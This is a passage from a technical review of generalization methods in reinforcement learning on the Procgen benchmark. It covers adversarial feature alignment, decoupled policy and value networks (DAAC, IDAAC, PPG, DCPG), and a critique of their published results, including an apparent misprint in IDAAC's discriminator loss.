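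Full alignment prevents the encoder from representing the one feature a perfect player needs, whether the pit is on the next square, because the pit is there more often in short levels. On recordings of perfect play, the agent must therefore jump in the same share of frames in short and long levels. If it jumps in 10% of frames, it jumps at no more than 40% of the pits in short levels. If it jumps in 25% of frames, it makes at least 1.5 needless jumps per long level.

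Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, prove a general version for two-way classification. Let $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ be the error rates in the two domains, and let $d_{JS}$ be the Jensen–Shannon distance, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the correct labels $Y$ differ more between domains than the features $Z$ do, then

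$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\ \ge\ \tfrac12\left(d_{JS}(Y_S,Y_T)-d_{JS}(Z_S,Z_T)\right)^2$$

Suppose jumping is right in 10% of one level's frames and 90% of another's. The distance between the two label distributions is 0.73, so with identical features the two error rates must add up to at least 0.27. Counting errors directly raises this minimum to 0.8, because a policy that jumps in a fraction $q$ of frames in both levels is wrong in at least $|q-0.1|$ of the first level's frames and $|0.9-q|$ of the second's.

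In practice the penalty is soft, so the encoder can keep a useful feature if it reduces the critic's loss by more than the penalty adds. In the toy game, a classifier given only whether a pit is next can reduce its loss from 0.693 to about 0.673, so keeping the feature adds a penalty of about $0.02\beta\lambda$. With pit frequencies of 10% and 90%, the classifier's loss falls to 0.325 and the penalty rises to $0.37\beta\lambda$. The damage therefore depends on how much the levels differ and on the size of $\beta\lambda$.

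Even when both domains need each action equally often, alignment can match the wrong situations. Zhao and colleagues construct two domains that one classifier can label perfectly, then shift the inputs so that the features overlap exactly. Positive cases from one domain then have the same features as negative cases from the other, so the error rates of any classifier using those features add up to 1 across the two domains. This is a greater danger for WAPPO, which has no rewards from the target domain to reveal the mistake. DARL gets rewards from all its training domains, so a mismatch would raise its critic's loss.

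Zhao and colleagues also ran gradient reversal on three sets of digit images in which the digits occur with different frequencies. Accuracy on the target domain rose within the first ten iterations and then slowly fell, while accuracy on the source domain kept rising and so did not reveal the decline. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) calls learning invariant features while minimizing source error fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds examples where the domains partly overlap and ordinary training on the source alone does better.

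DARL's backgrounds largely avoid the problem because the body moves the same way in front of each one. But in reinforcement learning the frequencies also depend on the agent. If it learns to walk sooner in front of one background, frames of walking become evidence of that background, and for a while the adversary penalizes features that show walking. The same could happen in WAPPO if a less skilled policy collected the target images.

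### Classifiers that miss what the policy can use

A weak classifier has the opposite problem of leaving information about the background in the features. Suppose two features are each 1 or −1 at random, but their product is always 1 in deserts and −1 in forests. A linear classifier can only guess the background, while a policy network with a hidden layer can easily compute the product. Ganin and Lempitsky's theoretical argument therefore holds only if the classifier can represent any disagreement between two label predictors. DARL's classifier has 100 hidden units, while its policy has two hidden layers of 1,024.

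A strong classifier can be hard to train against. In the two-domain example, the encoder's gradient is proportional to $1-q$, so it nearly vanishes once the classifier is almost always right. Swapping the domain labels in the encoder's loss makes the gradient proportional to $q$ instead, but Ganin and Lempitsky saw no significant improvement from this.

Tachet des Combes, Bachman and van Seijen (2018), in *Learning Invariances for Policy Generalization*, found that an agent can learn to hide the domain from a classifier without generalizing any better. In their game, a rectangle must jump over an obstacle from one exact distance. The floor height and obstacle position vary, giving 1,271 tasks, and the agent trained on six. An adversarial classifier tried to identify the task from one of the agent's hidden layers, and the agent learned to make the classifier's predictions uncertain. A map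 of the features showed a clear cluster for each task before adversarial training and none afterwards. Yet the agent generalized no better than the baseline, which solved 36 of the 1,265 unseen tasks. Changing the classifier's size made no significant difference. A form of data augmentation that placed the game screen at random positions inside a larger black screen raised the number solved to as many as 1,263.

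One possible explanation is that the agent memorizes inside the encoder. The encoder could recognize each of the six tasks, look up where to jump, and output only a signal that means "jump now". That signal is the same in every task, so the classifier can't use it to tell the tasks apart. But the encoder has no memorized place to jump for a new obstacle position. Tachet des Combes and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, an adversary that receives only the features can't prevent memorization, however strong it is.

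### Using the 200 training levels as classes

No published study appears to explicitly test a 200-way level classifier as an adversary on Procgen. The closest is a version of DARL that Lee and colleagues ran as a baseline for SAR. They trained it on 200 levels and say it used style labels, but they don't state the number of classes. It has about 52,000 more parameters than their PPO agent. A single layer from 256 features to 200 classes would have 51,400, so the labels may well have been the level seeds. The table gives returns on unseen levels, with standard deviations over three runs.

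| Game | PPO | DARL |
|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 30.4 ± 11.1 | 22.0 ± 10.7 |
| Climber | 6.7 ± 1.3 | 7.0 ± 1.4 |
| Jumper | 6.0 ± 2.7 | 7.7 ± 1.5 |
| Ninja | 6.0 ± 2.8 | 7.3 ± 0.6 |
| CoinRun | 8.7 ± 1.2 | 9.3 ± 1.2 |
| Maze | 4.7 ± 0.6 | 3.7 ± 1.2 |
| BigFish | 10.4 ± 3.3 | 9.1 ± 4.1 |
| Dodgeball | 4.1 ± 1.8 | 4.5 ± 2.7 |

DARL is ahead in five games and behind in three, but no difference is larger than about 1.4 times its standard error, so the experiment can't show whether the adversary helped. The scores for CoinRun, Jumper, Maze and Ninja are all multiples of one third before rounding, which suggests that each run was tested on only about ten episodes.

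Garcin and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognize the 200 levels, but they stopped its gradients from reaching the agent, so it measured level information without removing any. Garcin, Guo and colleagues had earlier used such a classifier to decide which levels the agent should play more often, favoring those that were hard to identify (*How the level sampling process impacts zero-shot generalisation in deep reinforcement learning*, 2023). Of the sampling strategies they compared, this one reduced the generalization gap the most, but it also reduced training returns so much that the smaller gap didn't make up for the loss.

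## Separating the policy's features from the value function's

Adversarial methods penalize an encoder for level information it has learned, while decoupling methods address one reason it learns that information. When the policy and the value function share an encoder, the value loss can favor features that identify the level. Raileanu and Fergus call this the policy-value asymmetry, and their decoupled advantage actor-critic (DAAC) uses separate encoders for the policy and the value function.

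### Two Ninja levels with the same first move

In Ninja, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always to its right, and nothing otherwise. In the two levels that PPO finished in 24 and 50 steps, the first frames show equivalent arrangements of bombs and platforms against different backgrounds. The best move in both is to go right. With a discount factor of 0.999, the values of the two openings are

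$$V_1=10\cdot 0.999^{24}\approx 9.76,\qquad V_2=10\cdot 0.999^{50}\approx 9.51$$

The rest of the level is off screen, so the positions of the objects can't explain the difference. To predict both values exactly, a critic has to recognize the level, for example by associating a black background with 9.76 and a blue one with 9.51. A policy that uses the same features may then depend on the background too.

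The advantage can differ much less. If the agent stands still for one step and then plays perfectly, it reaches the goal one step later, so the advantage of standing still is

$$A=\gamma V-V=-0.001\,V$$

This advantage is −0.0098 in the short level and −0.0095 in the long one. The two differ by 0.00025, a thousandth of the difference between the values. But an action that ends the episode without a reward has an advantage of $-V$, which is −9.76 in the short level and −9.51 in the long one, so its advantage depends on the level's length as much as the value does.

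When values differ by only 0.25, memorizing levels reduces the critic's error very little. A critic that predicted 9.64 for both openings would have a squared error of only about 0.016. Levels the agent often loses may matter more. PPO's average return on the Ninja training levels is 7.3, so it fails about a quarter of the time. If it always wins one level and always loses another, their openings differ in value by almost 10, and a critic that can't tell them apart has a squared error of about 24.

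The critic's predictions suggest memorization. Raileanu and Fergus plotted PPO's predicted value over a Ninja level. With 200 training levels, it rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, as the true value does. With 10,000 training levels, this trend disappeared. In Climber, Jumper and Ninja, the predicted values of opening frames also generally varied less between levels when the agent had trained on more levels.

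### Why two separate networks trained badly

The simplest remedy is to train the policy and the value function as separate networks. Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues tried this with PPO on Procgen in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020). According to Raileanu and Fergus, performance was much worse than with a shared network, even in training, and in many games the agent made no visible progress.

Cobbe and colleagues attribute the benefit of sharing a network between the policy and the value function to the policy's sparse, noisy gradients. A reward at the end of a 50-step episode gives little information about which actions helped. The value loss provides a target for every frame, and in a shared network it trains the encoder to detect objects that also matter for choosing actions. They suspect that sharing is especially important for image inputs, since separate networks often work well on tasks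 with smaller inputs.

Sharing also has drawbacks. The two losses may require conflicting changes to the encoder, so their relative weights have to be chosen. If the critic's loss dominates, the features may predict value well but be poor for choosing actions, and an inaccurate critic can destabilize training if the policy's loss dominates (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The policy and the critic in a shared network must also normally train on the same data, with the same number of passes over it.

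### Decoupled advantage actor-critic

DAAC keeps the networks separate but gives the policy network a second task, which is to predict the advantage of the action the agent took. The policy network, with weights $\theta$, has one output for the policy and one for the advantage. It maximizes

$$J_{\text{DAAC}}(\theta)=J_\pi(\theta)+\alpha_s S_\pi(\theta)-\alpha_a L_A(\theta),\qquad L_A(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat A_t-A_\theta(s_t,a_t))^2\big]$$

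Here $J_\pi$ is PPO's clipped objective and $S_\pi$ is the entropy bonus. The value network has its own weights $\phi$ and minimizes

$$L_V(\phi)=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V_t-V_\phi(s_t))^2\big]$$

Its target, $\hat V_t$, is the discounted reward the agent actually collected from step $t$ onward. Gradients from this loss never reach the policy network. The value network affects the policy only through the advantage estimates:

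$$\hat A_t=\sum_{k\ge t}(\gamma\lambda)^{k-t}\delta_k,\qquad \delta_k=r_k+\gamma V_\phi(s_{k+1})-V_\phi(s_k)$$

This formula, called generalized advantage estimation, adds up one-step estimates and gives later ones less weight. With $\gamma=0.999$ and $\lambda=0.95$, each weight is about 5% smaller than the one before, so the estimate depends mainly on the next 20 or so steps.

One round of training works as follows:

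1. Play 64 copies of the game for 256 steps each, which gives 16,384 recorded steps.
2. Use the value network and the recorded rewards to compute $\hat V_t$ and $\hat A_t$.
3. Train the policy network for one pass over the data, with $\alpha_a=0.25$.
4. Train the value network for nine passes over the same data.

DAAC allows less frequent value updates, but Raileanu and Fergus got the best overall results on Procgen by updating the value network every round. In each round, the policy network makes one pass over the data and the value network makes nine. Each pass consists of eight gradient steps, so the policy network gets 8 steps and the value network gets 72. In ordinary PPO, the shared network makes three passes, or 24 steps. IDAAC uses the same design as DAAC and adds an adversarial loss to the policy network.

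### Putting value prediction back

Raileanu and Fergus tested two variants that again use value prediction to train the policy's features. The first, DVAC, keeps the separate value network but has the policy network predict the value instead of the advantage. The second, AAC, is PPO's single network with an added advantage output, so gradients from both the value and the advantage train the encoder.

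Over five seeds, DAAC had higher returns than both variants, AAC and DVAC, in most games, on both training and unseen levels. In the others, such as CaveFlyer and Maze, the results were comparable. AAC's weaker results suggest that predicting the advantage doesn't undo the harm from value gradients. DVAC has the same kind of separate critic as DAAC, so a more accurate critic can't fully explain DAAC's lead.

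The comparison with AAC is less controlled because AAC's single network can't be trained with one pass for the policy and nine for the critic. The comparison with DVAC is more informative, but it shows only that predicting the advantage works better than predicting the value under this training schedule. Testing whether predicting the advantage is useful in itself would require a third variant with two networks, the same schedule and no extra output.

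Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge they have no firm theoretical argument for why predicting the advantage improves generalization. They suggest that it may discourage memorizing the remaining length of an episode, or that the advantage may be more closely related to the underlying state than to its appearance.

### Value loss and the number of training levels

Raileanu and Fergus also trained PPO agents on 200, 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 levels. In most games, agents trained on more levels did better on unseen ones but had a higher value loss at the end of training. On a single level, by contrast, a more accurate value function usually goes with better play. They take this result as evidence that fitting the value function closely makes a shared encoder overfit.

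But the number of levels could explain both trends. All the agents trained for 25 million steps, so the agent with 10,000 levels got only 2,500 steps per level, a fiftieth as many as the agent with 200. Adding levels makes their values harder to memorize and memorized actions less useful to the policy. The value loss and the test score would therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. A better test would keep the levels the same and change only how closely the critic fits their values.

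### Phasic policy gradient

Phasic policy gradient (PPG), the method that Cobbe and colleagues developed, also uses two networks. But it deliberately trains the policy's encoder to predict the value, which is called value distillation. Training alternates between two phases:

1. In the policy phase, the agent collects 32 batches of data, one after another. After each batch, the policy network makes one pass to improve the policy, and the value network makes one pass to improve its predictions.
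2. In the auxiliary phase, both networks make six passes over all 32 batches. The value network continues to learn the value, and an extra output on the policy network learns it too.

During the auxiliary phase, the policy network minimizes

$$L^{\text{joint}}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_\theta(s_t)-\hat V_t\right)^2\right]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s_t),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s_t)\right)\right]$$

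The first term trains the encoder to predict the value. The second penalizes changes in the action probabilities, so the features can change while the agent's behavior stays roughly the same. The extra value output serves only to train the features, since the separate value network supplies the advantages.

PPG learned faster than a highly tuned PPO in nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues found that one policy pass per batch was almost always optimal or close to it for PPG, whereas PPO did best with three. They concluded that PPO's extra passes mainly help the critic. Running the auxiliary phase too often hurt performance, and they think this is because each auxiliary phase interferes with the policy's training.

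"Phasic Policy Gradient" also tests a single-network version of PPG. This version stops the value gradient before it reaches the shared layers in the policy phase, but lets it through in the auxiliary phase. It did almost as well as the two-network version, so a separate encoder isn't essential. It may be enough to let the value loss change the encoder only in occasional, controlled updates.

*PPG Reloaded* (2023) disputes part of this explanation. In experiments on all 16 games, PPG did just as well with fewer passes for the value function and more frequent distillation, as long as the penalty on policy changes stayed strong and the data stayed diverse.

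### Delaying the critic

Moon, Lee and Song (2022), in *Rethinking Value Function Learning for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced delayed-critic policy gradient (DCPG), which goes back to a single encoder. It follows PPG's two phases, but in the policy phase it also penalizes changes in the critic's predictions:

$$C_V(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_t\left[\left(V_\theta(s_t)-V_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(s_t)\right)^2\right]$$

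The critic learns new values only in the auxiliary phase, from 32 batches at once. It therefore lags behind the improving policy, and early in training its predictions are too low. In most games, they reach the true values by the end.

Moon and colleagues designed DCPG after finding signs that critics memorize individual states. They measured what they call stiffness, which is the similarity between the gradients of the value loss $J_V$ for two states:

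$$\rho(s,s')=\frac{\nabla_\phi J_V(s)^{\top}\,\nabla_\phi J_V(s')}{\|\nabla_\phi J_V(s)\|\,\|\nabla_\phi J_V(s')\|}$$

If stiffness is positive, an update that improves the prediction for one of two states tends to improve it for the other. Stiffness near zero means that learning about one state does little for the other, as expected if the network memorizes each state separately. In PPG, average stiffness fell in most games as the number of training levels rose from 1 to 200. In 12 of the 16 games, DCPG had higher stiffness than PPG at every number of training levels.

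They also regularized PPG's critic directly, with the number of training levels fixed at 200. One version lowered the critic's discount factor from 0.999 to 0.995, and another penalized large predictions. Each raised the training and test scores by about 10 points, on a scale where PPO scores 100. This is better evidence that an overfitted critic is harmful than the PPO runs on 200 to 10,000 levels, because the levels stayed the same. But the training score rose as well, so the benefit wasn't limited to generalization.

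The result also suggests that level length is only part of the cause of overfitting. With a discount factor of 0.995, the two Ninja openings are worth 8.87 and 7.78, a difference more than four times as large as before. If memorizing length were the main cause, the lower discount factor should increase overfitting in games like Ninja. The lower factor may help in games with frequent rewards, where the critic no longer has to predict as far ahead.

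To separate the delayed critic's two roles, Moon and colleagues added a second value network, trained without a delay, to compute the advantages, and used the delayed critic only to train the features. This version had a test score of 174.4, compared with 160.3 for PPG and 184.5 for the full DCPG. These differences are large compared with the variation over ten runs. Most of DCPG's lead over PPG therefore seems to come from better features, and the rest from using the delayed critic to compute advantages.

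### When value information helps the policy

These results appear to contradict the case for DAAC. In DVAC, training the policy network to predict the value made it generalize worse, but PPG and DCPG also train the policy network to predict the value, and both generalize better than PPO. Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on what the encoder learns about the value.

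An agent that inspects parts on an assembly line illustrates the policy-value asymmetry. It earns a reward for accepting a good part or rejecting a defective one, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The policy needs only one piece of information, whether the current part is defective. A perfect agent earns the same reward for every part, so its value depends only on how many parts are left. If the policy had only that number as input, its best option would be to reject everything.

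The example shows that the most compact features for one task can be useless for the other. Sharing could still work here, because a large enough shared encoder could represent both facts. The number of parts left also varies from level to level, so it contains information about which level the agent is in.

Some value information is the same in every level, however. With $Z$ for the features, $V$ for the value and $L$ for the level, the information in the features about the value splits into two parts:

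$$I(Z;V)=\underbrace{I(Z;V\mid L)}_{\text{level-invariant}}+\underbrace{I(Z;L)-I(Z;L\mid V)}_{\text{level-specific}}$$

Suppose a feature indicates whether the goal is on screen, which it is in half the frames of every level. If the value is 9.9 when the goal is visible and 9.6 when it isn't, the feature contains one bit of information about the value and none about the level. A background that distinguishes a short level from a long one can also contain one bit about the value, but all of it is level-specific. If the other terms stay the same, learning more level-specific value information increases $I(Z;L)$, the information the features contain about the level.

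The methods train the policy's encoder on batches of very different sizes. Garcin and colleagues argue that large, diverse batches encourage the encoder to learn level-invariant features.

| Method | Encoders | Extra training for the policy's encoder | Recorded steps used at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | Predict the value | 16,384 |
| DAAC | 2 | Predict the advantage | 16,384 |
| DVAC | 2 | Predict the value | 16,384 |
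| PPG | 2 | Predict the value | 524,288 |
| DCPG | 1 | Predict the value, with a delay | 524,288 |

For example, if episodes last 500 steps, 16,384 steps cover only parts of at most 128 levels. An encoder can reduce the value loss by detecting whatever distinguishes those levels. The 524,288 steps in PPG's auxiliary phase contain about 1,000 episodes, or roughly five for each of the 200 levels, so a feature has to help predict value across a much wider range of situations.

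Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase from 1 to 32 times the size of a PPO batch, while keeping the number of gradient updates the same. The extra updates accounted for most of the increase in level information, but returns and value information increased only when the encoder learned from large, diverse batches.

This fits the results for DVAC and PPG. DVAC distills value information from one small batch at a time, while PPG distills it from 32 batches together. Batch size may not be the only reason for the difference, because PPG also penalizes changes to the policy during distillation, which *PPG Reloaded* found to be important. Garcin and colleagues inferred from the effect of diverse data that the useful information was level-invariant, because their measurements don't separate the two parts of the value information.

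### Small separate networks against large shared ones

Two encoders have about twice as many parameters as one, so a decoupled agent might do better simply because it is larger. Garcin and colleagues tested this by training shared and decoupled PPO agents with 0.6 to 4.8 million parameters. The decoupled agent had higher returns than a shared agent with four times as many parameters, so size doesn't explain its advantage.

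The training schedule might explain part of the difference between the shared and decoupled agents, however. The shared agents made three passes over each batch, while the decoupled agents made one pass for the policy and nine for the critic, as in DAAC. The decoupled schedule trains the critic much more without also training the policy more, which Cobbe and colleagues had already found helpful. A shared agent with a similarly uneven schedule, like the single-network version of PPG, would have been a stronger baseline.

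These decoupled PPO agents had no advantage output and no value distillation, yet they did better than shared PPO on both training and unseen levels. This is surprising because two plain networks had trained badly in the earlier experiment by Cobbe and colleagues. The uneven schedule is a likely reason for the difference, although the two studies also used different code and different amounts of training. If so, a well-trained critic and fewer passes over the policy's own data were enough to train the policy well without a replacement for the value gradient.

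### Which extra tasks help the policy

Garcin and colleagues also added an advantage output to decoupled PPO, a comparison missing from the original DAAC experiments. With the same weight of 0.25 and the same schedule as DAAC, this made no noticeable difference to performance, and neither did adding an advantage output to PPG. DAAC's improvement over PPO may therefore come mostly from separating the networks and training them on different schedules. Even if predicting the advantage has no effect, DVAC could still do worse than DAAC because predicting the value from small batches is harmful.

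*Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adopts DAAC in its original form, including the advantage output, for an agent that selects optimization algorithms and has to generalize to new tasks. The paper justifies this choice by the policy-value asymmetry.

Other extra tasks had clearer effects on the policy. Data augmentation, which alters the training images, improved training and test returns for PPO, PPG and DCPG. Predicting the game's dynamics tended to help PPG and DCPG but not PPO, which trains on smaller batches. MICo, which arranges the features so that distances between states reflect differences in value, generally reduced returns and usually increased level information.

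In the dynamics task from Moon and colleagues, a small network takes two states and an action and predicts whether the second state followed the first and whether the agent took that action. Adding this task to DCPG raised the test score from 184.5 to 202.2. Checking only whether the second state followed the first raised the score to 195.9, while checking only the action had almost no effect.

From these results, Garcin and colleagues suggest that what an encoder learns to predict matters less than whether it learns level-invariant information about that target. Dynamics prediction supports this, since it helped only the methods with large batches. MICo is a partial exception because it usually hurt performance even in those methods.

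### How the critic influences the agent's experience

A policy still depends on the critic when the two have separate networks. After decoupling, the PPO policy's features contained 37% more information about the value than with a shared encoder, although no value gradient reached them. To explain this, Garcin and colleagues considered whether the policy had become better at extracting value information from images or had begun to visit states whose images contain more of it.

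To tell these apart, they divided the value information in the features $Z$ by the amount available in the observed images $O$, giving $I(Z;V)/I(O;V)$. This ratio was 89.3% for shared PPO and 90.1% for decoupled PPO, which is not a significant difference. The policy was therefore extracting about the same share as before, but from images that contained more value information.

The critic can influence which states the agent visits because its predictions determine the advantages. An action with an overestimated advantage becomes more likely, so the agent collects more data from the states that action leads to. Garcin and colleagues believe that this biases the policy toward states that help the critic learn to predict value.

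A simpler explanation is that the decoupled agents played better and so reached states where the value was easier to see, but the experiments with MICo suggest that this is not the full explanation. When the researchers applied MICo only to the critic, the images contained more value information in most cases, but performance generally got worse.

Combining that critic with an advantage output on the policy sharply improved PPO and reduced the value information in the images. The advantage output alone had made no noticeable difference, so its usefulness may depend on how the critic biases the data.

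## Hiding the order of frames: the adversarial loss in IDAAC

IDAAC is DAAC with one extra adversarial loss on the policy's encoder. A discriminator takes the features of two frames from an episode and predicts which came first, while the encoder learns to keep the predicted probability at one half. Raileanu and Fergus reason that features that don't reveal the order of frames also don't reveal the number of remaining steps, which would otherwise identify the level.

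### The encoder's loss

Let $f_i$ and $f_j$ be the features of frames $s_i$ and $s_j$, and let $D_\psi(f_i,f_j)$ be the discriminator's probability that $s_i$ came first. The encoder minimizes

$$L_E(\theta)=-\tfrac12\log D_\psi(f_i,f_j)-\tfrac12\log\left[1-D_\psi(f_i,f_j)\right]$$

This loss is 1.20 when the discriminator outputs 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of 0.69 at an output of 0.5. Its gradient with respect to the discriminator's log-odds is $D-0.5$, so minimizing it moves outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 toward 0.5, whereas gradient reversal would keep pushing them past 0.5.

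The policy network maximizes DAAC's objective minus the new loss:

$$J_{\text{IDAAC}}(\theta)=J_{\text{DAAC}}(\theta)-\alpha_i L_E(\theta)$$

Training updates the policy network with the discriminator fixed, then the discriminator with the encoder fixed. The value network has no adversarial loss, so it can still learn how many steps remain.

### A misprint in the discriminator's loss

The discriminator's loss in the paper is

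$$L_D(\psi)=-\log D_\psi(f_i,f_j)-\log\left[1-D_\psi(f_i,f_j)\right]$$

Both terms contain the frames in the same order, which makes $L_D$ exactly twice $L_E$. The discriminator would then minimize its loss by always answering 0.5, and the encoder would have no opponent. A discriminator that learns to order frames needs the opposite order in the second term:

$$L_D(\psi)=-\log D_\psi(f_i,f_j)-\log\left[1-D_\psi(f_j,f_i)\right]$$

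Here $s_i$ is the earlier frame. The table compares two discriminators. One gives the correct order a probability of 0.9, regardless of which frame it receives first, and the other always guesses.

| Probability given to the correct order | $L_D$ as printed | $L_D$ with the second pair swapped | $L_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.41 | 0.21 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.69 |

The paper describes a discriminator that learns to predict which frame came first. Only the swapped version of the formula fits that description, so the printed version is probably a misprint, although the pseudocode repeats it. The instructions Raileanu and Fergus published with their code cover commands and settings but not the formula.

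The misprint may come from the work that inspired the loss. Denton and Birodkar (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations from Video*, split each video frame into "content", such as which objects are present, and "pose", which changes over time. Their discriminator predicts whether two pose vectors come from the same video, and the pose encoder learns to make the discriminator give both answers equal probability. The preprint also has the same pair in both terms of the discriminator's loss, while the conference version has a pair from one video in the first term and a pair from two different videos in the second.

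Denton and Birodkar's loss removes what stays the same throughout a video, whereas IDAAC's loss removes what changes steadily during an episode and does not affect what stays the same. A closer copy of the video method would train an adversary to predict whether two frames come from the same level, which would penalize level information directly.

### From order to remaining steps

The number of remaining steps falls by one with every frame, so a discriminator that could compute it from the features would always get the order right. Features that hide the order therefore can't contain an exact count. This argument doesn't rule out partial information about the remaining steps, although Raileanu and Fergus conclude that such features can't carry any.

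In the two Ninja levels that PPO finished in 24 and 50 steps, a feature might indicate only whether the background is black or blue. If the color stays the same throughout each level, the discriminator can only guess the order of frames from this feature. But the feature, which is the kind of cue that motivated IDAAC, still helps predict the number of remaining steps, which averages 12.5 over the frames of the short level and 25.5 over those of the long one.

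A feature can also hide the order while changing within an episode. Suppose it is 1 in the middle third of a nine-frame episode and 0 otherwise. In nine pairs of frames, the feature is 0 in the earlier frame and 1 in the later one, and in another nine it is the reverse, so it doesn't help to tell which frame came first. But a value of 1 still shows that the frame is near the middle of the episode.

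### From remaining steps to the level

The number of remaining steps gives information about which level is being played only if levels differ in length, and even then it gives little. In the larger toy game, half of the 200 levels take 4 actions and half take 10. If more than four actions remain, the level must be long. If four or fewer remain, there is a 71% chance that it is short. On average, the count in a random frame provides about 0.4 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify the level. In the opening frame, the count equals the length of the whole level and provides one bit.

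Episode length also depends on how the agent plays. An agent that dies early has a short episode even in a long level, and an agent finishes the same level in fewer steps as it improves. In their conference slides, Raileanu and Fergus describe the goal as features invariant to the episode step, which is more accurate than calling it invariance to the level.

It is also unclear how much DAAC's policy features encode about the remaining steps before the adversarial loss is added. In example levels from CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper, the advantages predicted by DAAC's policy network showed no clear trend during the episode, unlike PPO's predicted values. The features could still encode the step even if the advantage output doesn't use it. Training a separate discriminator on each method's features would show how much order information DAAC's and IDAAC's contain, but Raileanu and Fergus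 don't report such a test.

Raileanu and Fergus tested sensitivity to backgrounds. They took 1,000 frames from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each frame with different backgrounds, and measured how much each agent's features changed. In Ninja, Jumper and Climber, the features of both DAAC and IDAAC changed less than those of PPO and PPG. DAAC has no order loss, so its decoupling or training schedule may explain this result. The changes in action probabilities didn't differ significantly between methods, but Raileanu and Fergus consider that measurement inconclusive because some Procgen actions have the same effect.

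### When the agent needs to know how far it has got

Progress through an episode often determines the right action. In BigFish, the player grows by eating smaller fish, and its size determines which fish are safe to eat. In Miner, the agent should collect the diamonds before going to the exit. Features that show the player's size or the number of diamonds left also help order frames, so the loss penalizes them.

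Suppose an episode has ten frames, and the agent picks up a key halfway through. It should head for the key in the first five frames and for the door in the last five, so it needs a feature that shows whether it has the key. From that feature alone, the discriminator can order 25 of the 45 pairs of frames. If it gives the correct order of such a pair a probability of 0.999, $L_E$ is 3.45, about 2.8 more than at a probability of 0.5. With a weight of 0.001 on $L_E$, the extra penalty is 0.003, which is unlikely to outweigh the reward for using the key. With a weight of 0.2, the extra penalty is 0.55, and the encoder might stop encoding the feature.

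Denton and Birodkar ran into a similar problem with videos of two moving digits. Their adversarial loss removed so much content from the pose vector that the model couldn't match positions to digits, so they had to give the digits different colors.

*Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024) takes almost the opposite approach to time by giving the network several consecutive frames. It argues that one Procgen frame may not contain enough information to choose the best action, because levels with very different dynamics can share some frames. The two approaches are compatible in principle, since an agent can use recent motion without knowing whether it is near the start or the end of an episode.

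### DAAC with and without the order loss

IDAAC's PPO-normalized score on unseen Procgen levels is 163.7 ± 6.1, and DAAC's is 162.3 ± 6.2. The difference of 1.4 is about half its standard error over ten runs. On training levels, IDAAC scores 132.2 and DAAC scores 131.0. By these totals, nearly all of IDAAC's improvement over PPO comes from DAAC.

The results for individual games are slightly more favorable. On unseen levels, IDAAC averaged higher than DAAC in 12 games, lower in three and the same in one, with most differences within one standard deviation. If the loss had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) reran both methods in *Automatic Intrinsic Reward Shaping for Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using the released code, ten seeds and slightly different settings. IDAAC was ahead in nine games, behind in six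 and tied in one, which could easily be chance. They concluded that the extra loss did not significantly improve DAAC.

The table gives returns on unseen levels, with standard deviations, for eight of the games.

| Game | DAAC, Raileanu and Fergus | IDAAC, Raileanu and Fergus | DAAC, Yuan and colleagues | IDAAC, Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plunder | 20.7 ± 3.3 | 23.3 ± 1.4 | 20.6 ± 1.5 | 23.5 ± 1.1 |
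| Miner | 8.6 ± 0.9 | 9.5 ± 0.4 | 8.5 ± 0.8 | 9.6 ± 0.1 |
| Climber | 7.8 ± 0.2 | 8.3 ± 0.4 | 7.2 ± 0.6 | 7.8 ± 0.3 |
| CaveFlyer | 4.6 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 0.6 | 4.7 ± 0.4 | 5.1 ± 0.3 |
| Ninja | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 6.8 ± 0.4 | 6.9 ± 0.6 | 6.7 ± 0.3 |
| Jumper | 6.5 ± 0.4 | 6.3 ± 0.2 | 6.3 ± 0.5 | 5.9 ± 0.3 |
| Heist | 3.3 ± 0.2 | 3.5 ± 0.2 | 3.5 ± 0.5 | 3.0 ± 0.3 |
| FruitBot | 28.6 ± 0.6 | 27.9 ± 0.5 | 27.6 ± 0.8 | 28.4 ± 0.8 |

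In Plunder, Miner, Climber and CaveFlyer, the loss raised the average by at least two standard errors in both studies, which is unlikely to be luck. In Heist and FruitBot, the differences were also at least two standard errors, but the loss raised the average in one study and lowered it in the other. Small differences in code or settings may therefore matter as much as the loss.

The published totals also don't match the published scores for individual games. Taking each game's average score as a percentage of PPO's and then averaging over the 16 games gives 169 for DAAC and 176 for IDAAC, a difference of about 7 points instead of 1.4. The same calculation gives a difference of 6.5 points in the results from Yuan and colleagues. Plunder, where PPO scores very little, accounts for about 3 points of the difference in each study. On this calculation the loss helps a little, adding about a tenth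 as much as the 69 points that DAAC gains over PPO.

### The choice of weight

Raileanu and Fergus tried weights of 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 for the order loss on Procgen and chose 0.001 as the best overall. Since that was the smallest weight they tried, an even smaller one might do as well or better, and a weight of zero would turn IDAAC back into DAAC.

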